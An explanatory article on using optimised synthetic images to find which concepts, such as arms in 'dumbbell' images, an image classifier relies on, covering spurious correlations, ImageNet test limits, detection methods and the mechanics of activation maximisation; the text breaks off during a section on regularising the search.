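# Using optimised synthetic images to find which concepts an image classifier relies on

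## Image classifiers, test sets and optimised images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Most classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled photographs. During training, the network learns which features count towards each class without engineers specifying them, and these features are hard to identify by inspecting the finished network. One way to investigate them is to have a computer construct an image that scores as high as possible for a class, and then look at what appears in it.

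Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave an early example in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They constructed images for several classes, and the ones for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training photographs had perhaps never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the training could not have taught the network to separate the dumbbell from the arm. They did not report counting the arms in the training photographs or testing the network on a photograph of a dumbbell alone.

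### What a classifier computes

The input to an image classifier is a long list of numbers. Most of the examples discussed in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) come from CaffeNet, a network that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 154,587 numbers.

These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made up of many small computing units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Its output is called its activation. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, a network typically has 10 to 30 layers. In their rough description, units in the first layer respond to edges and corners, units in the middle to shapes such as a door or a leaf,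 and units near the end to whole buildings or trees. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network classifies most of the training photographs correctly. *MAPS* (2026), a study of 20 standard vision models, lists 61.1 million weights for AlexNet, the network that CaffeNet copies.

The last layer has one unit per class. The output of that unit is the logit, the classifier's raw score for the class, written $f_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the logits into probabilities the network applies a function called softmax:

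$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}$$

The probability of a class can rise while its logit stays the same, if the logits of other classes fall. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph logits of 5, 3 and 1 for its three classes, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the second logit then falls to 1 and the others don't change, the probability of the first class rises to about 96%. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit rather than the probability to construct images for a class.

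### ImageNet and test accuracy

Much of the research on image classifiers uses photographs from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the collection was built. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most people use "ImageNet" to mean a subset made for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers found candidate images by entering each class name into image search engines, in English and several other languages. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site then voted on whether each picture showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five labelling errors.

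The validation and test images are held out, meaning that the network does not train on them. Test accuracy is the share of held-out images for which the labelled class has the highest logit. The organisers keep the labels of the competition's test images secret, so published figures usually refer to the 50,000 validation images. *MAPS* lists accuracies of 56.52% for AlexNet, 76.13% for ResNet-50 and 84.06% for ConvNeXt-Base. *ViT-5* (2026) introduces a newer design and reports 86.0% for a large model trained only on ImageNet. It describes ImageNet as still the most widely used benchmark for networks of this kind.

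According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score is an average over a particular set of images, used to infer the average over all the images that could have come from the same source. Three conditions are sufficient for this inference: the test images had no part in building the model, they are independent draws from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. ImageNet has enough validation images to estimate overall accuracy precisely. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Estimates for a single class are less precise, because each class has only 50 validation images, which raises the standard error to about 6 points.

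Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the extra validation and test images by the same method as the training images, so the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on images from the same distribution. It also means that all the sets share the habits of photographers who post pictures on the web. If people almost always photograph dumbbells in somebody's hand, the test photographs will have hands in them too, and a network whose "dumbbell" score depended on the hand would still get them right. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a dataset can only reveal how a network handles the features that the dataset contains. Constructed images can be used to test other features as well.

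Accuracy may also fail to reveal a programming mistake. Nguyen and colleagues describe a bug that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy may hardly suffer, because the swap is the same in training and testing. The researchers deliberately trained CaffeNet on such images and then constructed images for its units. The constructed images had the swapped colours, which anyone looking at them would notice.

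### Changing the image while the network stays fixed

Backpropagation, an algorithm used to train the network, can also be used to construct an image for a class. During training, it computes, for every weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The engineer then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. To construct an image, the engineer holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute, for every colour value in the image, how much the logit $f_c$ would change if that value changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x f_c(x)$, which has one entry for each of the 154,587 inputs.

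Simonyan and colleagues explain its meaning with the simplest possible classifier, one whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$f_c(x) = w_c^{\top} x + b_c$$

The input gradient is then the list of weights $w_c$. It is the same for every image, and a pixel with a large weight matters a lot to the class. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient differs from one image to the next and describes the logit well only near the current image. The search therefore proceeds in small steps. It usually starts from random noise, moves the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats.

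In its barest form, the aim of the search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_c(x)$$

which is to say: of all possible images, find the one with the highest logit for class $c$. Researchers call this activation maximisation. Nguyen and colleagues credit the idea to a report of 2009 by Erhan, Bengio and others, and Simonyan and colleagues believed themselves the first to apply it to classifiers for ImageNet.

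One could instead study the real photographs with the highest scores, but a photograph contains many things at once. When a picture of a bird on a branch scores high, the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation helps with this problem because it separates what causes a response from what only tends to accompany the cause. If only the branch raises the score, nothing in the objective favours adding a bird. The argument is sound for the bare objective, but that objective has a defect that makes it nearly useless on its own.

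### Images that score high and look like nothing

The formula for $x^*$ places no condition on the image, so the result can be static. Far more possible images look like static than like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues ran this unconstrained search on CaffeNet for the class "bell pepper". CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already described a related problem. The researchers took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. In one batch, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary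 image file, and hardly anyone could see it. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images without starting from a photograph. They used artificial evolution, changing images at random and keeping whichever version AlexNet scored highest for each class. When they mutated pixels one by one, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes the method produced images that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence and that people would not recognise. A different encoding, which favours regular patterns, raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

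The term "adversarial example" originally meant a photograph with invisible alterations, but it has since come to include these unrecognisable pictures, also called "fooling images" or "rubbish examples". Olah and colleagues use it for the noise that an unconstrained search produces. The wider sense, which covers any input that scores high but in which a person can recognise nothing, is the one that matters for constructing images.

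Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such inputs exist mostly because networks behave in a largely linear way. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that changing a colour value by one step moves the chosen class's logit up or down by 0.0001 on average, so that no single pixel has much effect. Shifting all 154,587 values by one step, each in the direction that raises the logit, would raise it by about 15, even if nothing recognisable appeared in the picture. In a classifier with 1,000 classes that started out level, and with the other logits unchanged, that would take the probability of the chosen class from 0.1% to over 99.9%.

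So every practical method adds something to the bare objective to keep the search from producing noise. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that the bare search "doesn't work very well", so they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

Some fooling images from the evolution experiment do contain recognisable features of their class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. An auditor is looking for such features, provided that they appear in a form a person can name.

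### Spurious correlations

Unlike noise, an arm in an optimised image of a dumbbell is easy to recognise and plausibly comes from the training photographs. It may reflect a spurious correlation, which is a link between a concept and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. An arm does not define the dumbbell class because a dumbbell can also sit on a rack.

The word "spurious" comes from statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a link between two variables is causal if changing one changes the other. The link between the tide and the brightness of the night is spurious, because both depend on the phase of the moon and holding back the sea would not darken the sky. The link is still stable, so one could use it to make fair predictions. A spurious correlation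 is therefore not always harmful, but it does harm when the circumstances that sustain it change.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. They explain that ordinary training doesn't prevent this because it minimises the average error over the training images, regardless of whether the network uses the right features. If the token is easier to detect than the disease and appears with the label nearly as often, the network is likely to use the token.

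Some of these mistakes show up in ordinary test images. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a photograph with a ski mask and the Alps, for which a model predicts "ski" although there are no skis. To count such cases, the study compiled 1,019 pairs of ImageNet classes that often occur together and checked whether a wrong prediction and a true label formed one of the pairs. For the best models of the time, up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects were of this kind. The count leaves out concepts that are not ImageNet classes, such as arms.

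A network does not necessarily use a spurious correlation present in the data. The network relies on the arm if adding or removing the arm, while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, changes the network's output.

### The four steps of an audit

An audit with constructed images proceeds as follows.

1. Optimise: search for images that get a very high score for the class, with some constraint that keeps out noise.
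2. Look at the images and note what appears in them besides the object itself, or in its place.
3. Form a hypothesis about the network, for instance that an arm raises the "dumbbell" score.
4. Test the hypothesis on new images that played no part in the search, preferably photographs with and without the suspected concept.

The dumbbell example stops after the third step. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case that goes through all four steps, using a network that writes captions instead of choosing a class. They searched for images that would make it produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees with no birds. This suggested that a branch might be enough to make the network mention a bird. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The network's caption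 for the edited photograph still mentioned a bird.

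## Reliance on a concept that the test data lack

When Nguyen and colleagues erased the bird from the photograph, the captioning network still mentioned a bird, so the branch was enough for it to do so. Erasing the branch and keeping the bird would have tested whether the network needs the branch. The two edits can give different answers, so anyone who claims that a network relies on branches should specify whether they mean that a branch is enough or that it is necessary.

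### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Let $x$ be an image that contains a concept, and $x^-$ the same image with the concept removed and everything else unchanged. The effect of the concept on the logit for class $c$ is then

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x^-)$$

A classifier relies on the concept for class $c$ if this difference is clearly not zero on typical images. Two different images rarely get exactly the same logit, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts. A simple test is whether the predicted class changes. The concept is necessary in an image if the classifier assigns $x$ to the class but not $x^-$. It is sufficient if the classifier assigns the class to an image that contains the concept without the object.

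An invented classifier with two inputs illustrates the possible combinations. Let $D$ be 1 if the image shows a dumbbell and 0 if not, and let $A$ be 1 if it shows an arm and 0 if not. The classifier computes $s = uD + vA$, where $u$ and $v$ are weights, and labels the image "dumbbell" if $s$ is at least 1.

| $u$ | $v$ | Held dumbbell | Bare dumbbell | Arm alone | Role of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
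| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 0, no | none |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7, yes | 1.2, yes | 0.5, no | only raises the score |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2, yes | 0.6, no | 0.6, no | necessary |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4, yes | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | sufficient |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4, yes | 0.2, no | 1.2, yes | necessary and sufficient |

All five versions recognise a held dumbbell. An auditor who only removes arms and checks the predicted class will miss the version for which an arm is sufficient but not necessary, because the dumbbell alone still takes the score over the threshold. An auditor who only adds arms to other pictures will miss the version that needs both the dumbbell and the arm.

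Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure sufficiency over many images. They take images that lack the concept and that the classifier does not assign to class $j$, add the concept to each, and count how often the prediction switches to $j$. If $x^+$ is the image with the concept added, their "spurious score" is

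$$P\big(\arg\max_k f_k(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max_k f_k(x) \neq j\big)$$

This is a demanding test, because the added concept has to outweigh whatever evidence the image contains for its own class.

A classifier may not rely on a concept for a class even if the concept often appears with that class or is encoded in the network. The classifier in the first row of the table makes no use of arms, however often they appear with dumbbells. A concept is encoded in a network if someone could work out from the activations whether the concept is present. A network could encode arms because they help it recognise another class, but give them no weight for "dumbbell".

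### How a test set can lack a concept

The simplest case is a concept that never appears in the test images. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. If none of her test images has the tag, her accuracy figure will be the same as if the network ignored it.

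More often, the test images contain the concept but nobody has labelled it. ImageNet's labels record that a photograph shows a dumbbell, but not whether somebody is holding it. Suppose half of the test dumbbells were lying on the floor, with no arm in view. A classifier that needed to see an arm to recognise a dumbbell would score about 50% on the class, and the auditor would see the low score but not the reason for it. Sorting the photographs by whether they contain an arm would reveal the reason, so only the labels are missing.

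Labels don't help if the concept appears in every image of the class. An auditor might have 50 test photographs of dumbbells, the number ImageNet provides per class for validation, all showing an arm holding the dumbbell. Two of the classifiers from the table, the one that ignores the arm and the one that needs both the arm and the dumbbell, would classify all 50 correctly. By the usual statistics, the auditor could be 95% confident that each has an accuracy above 94% on photographs from the same source. But on 50 new photographs of bare dumbbells, the first classifier would score 100% and the second 0%.

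A larger test set from the same source might separate them if bare dumbbells were just rare in that source, but not if the source contained none. If bare dumbbells made up 2% of the source, a sample of 50 would contain none about 36% of the time.

Some ImageNet photographs in other classes show people's arms but no dumbbell. If an arm is sufficient for a classifier to predict "dumbbell", it would mislabel some of these photographs, which would lower its score on the other classes. If an arm is necessary but not sufficient, the classifier would not make these mistakes, so no image in the test set would reveal the problem.

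### Audits that start from a dataset

Several methods try to get more out of the images that an auditor already has. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, deal with unlabelled concepts. They need images with class labels, a person to inspect a few of them, and one network with units that are easy to interpret. They use a network with adversarial training, which means that its engineers trained it on photographs altered to cause mistakes. For each ImageNet class they select the five units in the next-to-last layer that contribute most to the logit. A person looks at the five images of the class that excite each unit most, together with heatmaps of where the unit responds, and decides whether it responds to the object or to something else, such as the water around an otter. Each image then gets a score for how strongly it excites the units of the latter kind:

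$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of units that the person marked as spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class.

The method ranks the images in each class, such as otter images from roughly the most water to the least. It also calculates a gap, which is a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Wang and colleagues calculated this gap for 89 networks. Averaged over classes, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on images without the spurious concepts.

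Because the score is relative to the class, some images always rank last, whether or not they lack the concept. If all 50 dumbbells are in somebody's hand, the ten lowest-ranked ones are too, and both classifiers in the example have a gap of zero. The person inspecting the heatmaps might still notice the arm, but could not use the ranking to confirm that it matters. The gap also compares different photographs, not two versions of the same one. Otters on land might be harder to recognise for another reason, such as grass hiding part of the animal.

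An auditor who can remove the arm from an existing photograph does not need to find a bare dumbbell. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove parts of the image one at a time. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a separate item called a token. The one in the study makes 196 tokens from an image, and it still gives an answer if some are missing. For each token $k$, the researchers record how far the probability of the correct class falls when they leave it out:

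$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

The method needs class labels and a bounding box for each image, which is a rectangle that somebody has drawn around the object. It produces two ratios per image. The first divides the average influence of the tokens outside the box by the average influence of those inside it. The second divides the influence of the most influential token outside the box by that of the most influential token inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. On images that all three tested networks classified correctly, the second ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained in the ordinary way with labels, and 0.35 for a network of the same design initially trained with DINO, which uses no labels.

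This test could distinguish the two dumbbell classifiers using only images of held dumbbells, if the arm lies outside the box. But it can miss reliance on the arm when a forearm covers many patches, because leaving out one of them may hardly change the probability. If the arm is sufficient for the classification but not necessary, even removing all of it may have little effect. Anything inside the box also counts as part of the object, including a hand around the handle. Kang and colleagues had to set aside 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 validation images because the box covered nearly the whole picture. Since the method only removes parts of existing images, it cannot detect reliance on a hospital tag that no image contains.

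A classifier's mistakes are the raw material for Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They need held-out images with class labels, some of which the network gets wrong, but no labels for concepts. For each class they cut patches from the images that the network assigned to it, collect the activations in a matrix $A$, and approximate it as

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0$$

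Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations that they treat as a concept, and $U$ contains the amount of each concept in each patch. They then take every misclassified image and shift its activations $a$ a step in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Suppose the correction tends to switch on a concept that corresponds to the sea when the network has missed a waterbird, and to switch it off when the network has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird. The sea then gets a high bias score for "waterbird". A waterbird's own features should change less consistently, because the missed waterbirds already have them and the landbirds never did.

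The method produces a ranked list of concepts for each class, with the patches that activate each concept most. Vitry and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. When they suppressed the high-scoring concepts inside the network, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the network had been using the high-scoring concepts.

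But a network that classifies all 50 held dumbbells correctly has no missed dumbbells to correct. If it doesn't mistake anything else for a dumbbell either, the method can't compute a score for the class. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when the network makes enough mistakes, and suggest using stress tests or images from a different source when it makes few.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train a network to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation with only a few units active at a time, which makes it easier to match each unit to a concept. They then build a graph of which concepts feed into which, called a concept circuit, from the network's weights and how often its units are active together. To look for spurious correlations, they also need images of the class, which they take from ImageNet and two other collections.

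They report how strongly each concept connects to the class and how often it is active in images of the class. If a concept is often active but weakly connected, the network encodes it but doesn't rely on it much. A strongly connected concept counts as spurious if it is rarely active, such as graffiti for "freight car", and as "causal" if it is often active. An arm that appears in every photograph of a dumbbell would therefore count as causal if the network relied on it. The extra collections only help if one of them contains dumbbells without an arm.

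To check the connections, Chen and colleagues took a transformer trained on ImageNet with labels and replaced the activations of the ten concepts most strongly connected to a class with their average values. Mean accuracy over 50 classes fell from 70% to 44%, but only to 66% when they did the same to randomly chosen concepts. For individual predictions, they also neutralised all the concepts outside the circuit, and then only those inside it. These interventions test sufficiency and necessity for units in the network rather than things in the picture. They show that the network uses a concept, but leave open whether the concept defines the class.

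Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, warn of the same problem in their method, which needs only class labels. For each class, a small additional model learns to predict when the classifier will be wrong, and the method flags images where this model and the classifier depend on different regions. They write that if a spurious concept is very common and the dataset has no counter-examples, the additional model may mistake it for a robust feature of the class. They recommend trying another dataset built for the same purpose.

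### Explanations and unsuspected concepts

In most of these methods, a person still has to look at the output and recognise the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations of a network's predictions help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a network spurious if its spurious score was above 0.85, and normal if the score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

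They then compared three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that influence the output most. TCAV measures how sensitive a class's logit is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps for spurious networks usually marked it. Depending on the type of heatmap, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps for normal networks also marked the tag, and their similarity to the ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

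When the X-ray had no tag, the heatmaps had nothing to mark, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not alert a user to the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the four types of heatmap, the maps from spurious and normal networks did differ. Their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the study's own rule of thumb. But the difference would not look like a tag, and a user normally has only one network, with no other to compare it with. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if somebody tested for them, but detected the blur poorly even when somebody tested for it. If nobody tested for the artefact, the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not reveal it.

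The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half of them about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating for networks that relied on spurious signals was 3 with each kind of explanation, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the networks. With the warning, the median was 2 for people using TCAV and 3 for those using the other explanations.

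Explanations may contain information about this reliance in a form that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each artefact on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which type of network had produced it. When the artefact was a small square, this classifier was right about 80% of the time with heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class without the square, it was right 84% of the time.

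This is a valid objection to the claim that explanations are uninformative when the artefact is absent, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable tool. The classifier was trained on 70 networks of each type, and all the spurious ones relied on the same square. An auditor looking for an unknown artefact would not have such a collection. Cardozo and colleagues also show that the earlier similarity measure is hard to interpret. In a test with artificial heatmaps and no artefact present, maps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.996, and maps designed to reveal the artefact perfectly had 0.991.

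A person can recognise a tag only if it is in the picture. An optimised image could contain a tag even if no photograph in the dataset does.

### Concepts from a class's usual surroundings

A ping-pong ball in a photograph of a match can be small enough to fit in a single patch. For every network that Kang and colleagues tested, "ping-pong ball" was among the three classes with the highest ratio of the most influential token outside the box to the most influential one inside, even on correctly classified images. Its ratio averaged between 3.2 and 4.8. The researchers explain that the networks infer the class from the rest of the scene when the ball is too small to detect reliably. By the definition above, the networks rely on the surroundings, but this is not clearly a mistake, since a person who saw a white speck above a green table would also use the table to identify it.

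If an auditor edits a picture and the classifier's output changes, the change is evidence of spurious reliance only if the correct label stays the same. A person has to judge whether it does, because the output doesn't show which concepts define the class. Wang and colleagues point out that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". If the auditor removes the water from a photograph of a lakeshore, the classifier should change its answer, because the picture no longer shows a lakeshore.

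The surroundings of one class are often the defining feature of another, as Wang and colleagues found for 63.8% of their spurious features. For "car wheel", accuracy was on average 54.2% lower on the images that showed the most of the car's body than on those that showed the least, presumably because the body is evidence for the various classes of car. Some of these errors reflect problems with the labels more than with the classifier. In the five classes where the concept did the most harm, 80% of the highest-ranked validation images contained objects from more than one class, so an answer that differed from the official label could be reasonable.

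It can also be hard to keep the rest of the picture the same. If an auditor removes the water from under a swimming otter, something has to replace it. An otter in a swimming pose on a lawn would look strange, and the classifier may respond to that or to traces of the editing. Kang and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement by leaving tokens out, which requires a network that accepts incomplete images.

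For cases like the otter, it is more useful to ask what role the water plays than whether it is legitimate. Many training photographs of otters contain water, so it is sensible for water to raise the "otter" score a little when the animal is small or blurred. This is mostly unobjectionable if the classifier still recognises an otter on grass and does not report one in an empty lake. If water is necessary, the classifier will miss the otter on grass, and if water is sufficient, it will report otters that aren't there. Which mistake matters more depends on the use. A camera fixed above a river records a lot of empty water and few otters on land, so its owner should worry mainly about false reports. Missed otters are the bigger concern for a wildlife hospital that photographs them on examination tables.

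## How an image is optimised for a class

An auditor can investigate what raises the "dumbbell" logit without a photograph of a bare dumbbell, because the search for a high-scoring image requires only the network. The search is a loop of a few hundred to a few thousand steps.

### The loop

1. Choose a starting image. Simonyan and colleagues started from zeros, which for their network stood for the average training photograph. Most later methods start from random noise.
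2. Run the image through the network and read off the logit for the chosen class. This is called the forward pass.
3. Compute the loss, which is the number that the search tries to reduce. In the simplest case it is the logit with its sign reversed, $-f_c(x)$.
4. Use backpropagation to compute how the loss would change with each colour value.
5. Move every colour value a little in the direction that reduces the loss.
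6. Return to step 2, or stop.

With the simplest loss, the update in step 5 is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f_c(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error. If it is too large, the image jumps beyond the region where the gradient describes the logit well. Many implementations use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps a running record of the gradient for each number and scales the steps accordingly. A number with a consistently small gradient then moves about as far as one with a large gradient.

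According to Nguyen and colleagues, the search can stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that either way, the search has at best found a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might score higher. For example, if the image optimised for "dumbbell" shows no arm, an image with an arm might still score higher.

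The loop has changed little since 2013. *SALVE* (2025) uses it to visualise combinations of units that matter for a class, and *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to a network that counts bacterial colonies.

### Logits and probabilities

Because rival classes also affect the probability, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit. When they tried the probability, the resulting images were less clear. The gradient of the probability suggests two possible reasons:

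$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla f_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla f_k\Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets includes the other classes, so the search can also make progress by removing evidence for them. The factor $P_c$ in front makes the gradient tiny at the start. If 1,000 classes start with equal probability, $P_c$ is 0.001, and the image hardly changes unless the optimiser compensates.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues also got better images by maximising logits, but were unsure whether probabilities did worse because of the rival classes or because they are harder to optimise. One way to separate the two explanations is to maximise the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is the same bracket without the factor $P_c$. Olah and colleagues tried a mathematically equivalent method and found it no better than maximising the probability itself. Nguyen and colleagues report that the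 logarithm worked well in their research, but they used a trained generator to keep the images realistic. The generator may explain the difference, since Olah and colleagues also note that strong constraints of this kind make probabilities usable.

Optimising the logit also has a drawback, because the image may excite the units for similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues found that an image optimised for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, sometimes more strongly. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports a similar effect in heatmaps of real photographs. For similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, the logit heatmaps look alike, but the probability heatmaps differ.

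Suppose a forearm adds 2 to the logit for "dumbbell" and 2 to the logit for "barbell". A search that maximises the "dumbbell" logit will add a forearm to the image. The classifier relies on the forearm by the definition of reliance, and a forearm in a picture of a banana could lead the classifier to label the picture "dumbbell". But the forearm doesn't help the classifier choose between a dumbbell and a barbell. An auditor interested in that choice should maximise the difference between the two logits, or the probability with a suitable constraint.

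### Where the noise comes from

Noise can raise a logit because many tiny changes add up, which follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linearity. The network's structure adds to the problem by putting fine patterns into the gradient.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a small filter slides across the image and computes a value at each stop. Engineers often shrink the image by making the filter move two pixels at a time, which is called a stride of 2. If the filter is three pixels wide, neighbouring stops overlap by one pixel, so every other pixel contributes to two stops and the rest to only one. When backpropagation adds up these contributions, it tends to give some pixels more weight than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the class. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) point out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the imbalance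 multiplies in two dimensions, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others, which creates a checkerboard pattern.

Max pooling, another way to shrink the image, divides a layer's output into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. Backpropagation then sends the block's whole gradient to the position of that value and none to the others. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet-50 and found a jump at every max-pooling operation. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so the pattern can't be something the network learned about its classes. When they replaced max pooling with averaging, the gradient contained much less fine detail.

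Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and used the rest to predict how a small change to the image would affect the network's output. The prediction was almost as good as with the full gradient. This suggests that a search could discard much of the gradient's fine detail and still find changes that raise the logit, but it doesn't rule out that noise can raise the logit.

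### Three simple remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The search then maximises

$$f_c(x) - \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\Big)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is called the total variation. In a row of 100 pixels that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the 99 differences of 0.2 add up to 19.8. A row with a single edge, 0.4 on the left half and 0.6 on the right, has a total variation of only 0.2. The penalty therefore allows a few clean edges but makes noise expensive.

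It also penalises real texture. The fine criss-cross pattern on a dumbbell's metal handle adds nearly as much to the penalty as noise of the same contrast, so the search may leave the pattern out even if the network relies on it. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues mention a filter that smooths an image while preserving its edges, but call it only a slight improvement.

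Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each forward pass. The search then looks for an image that scores well on average over these transformations:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f_c(T(x))\big]$$

Here $T$ is a random transformation, and the search usually draws a new one at each step. Noise that depends on an exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, but an arm remains recognisable. Shifting also reduces the checkerboard pattern. Odena and colleagues explain that the pattern falls on different pixels at different steps, so part of it cancels out.

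Large transformations could hide a concept that the network recognises only in one place or orientation. If a hospital always prints its tag upright in the top left corner, the network may respond to it only there. A search that keeps rotating and shifting the image would get a weak and inconsistent gradient for the tag.

The remaining remedy is to adjust the image's Fourier representation instead of its pixels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light and dark to ripples a couple of pixels wide. The search adjusts the strength of each wave, with scaling that makes the strengths of broad waves change more at each step.

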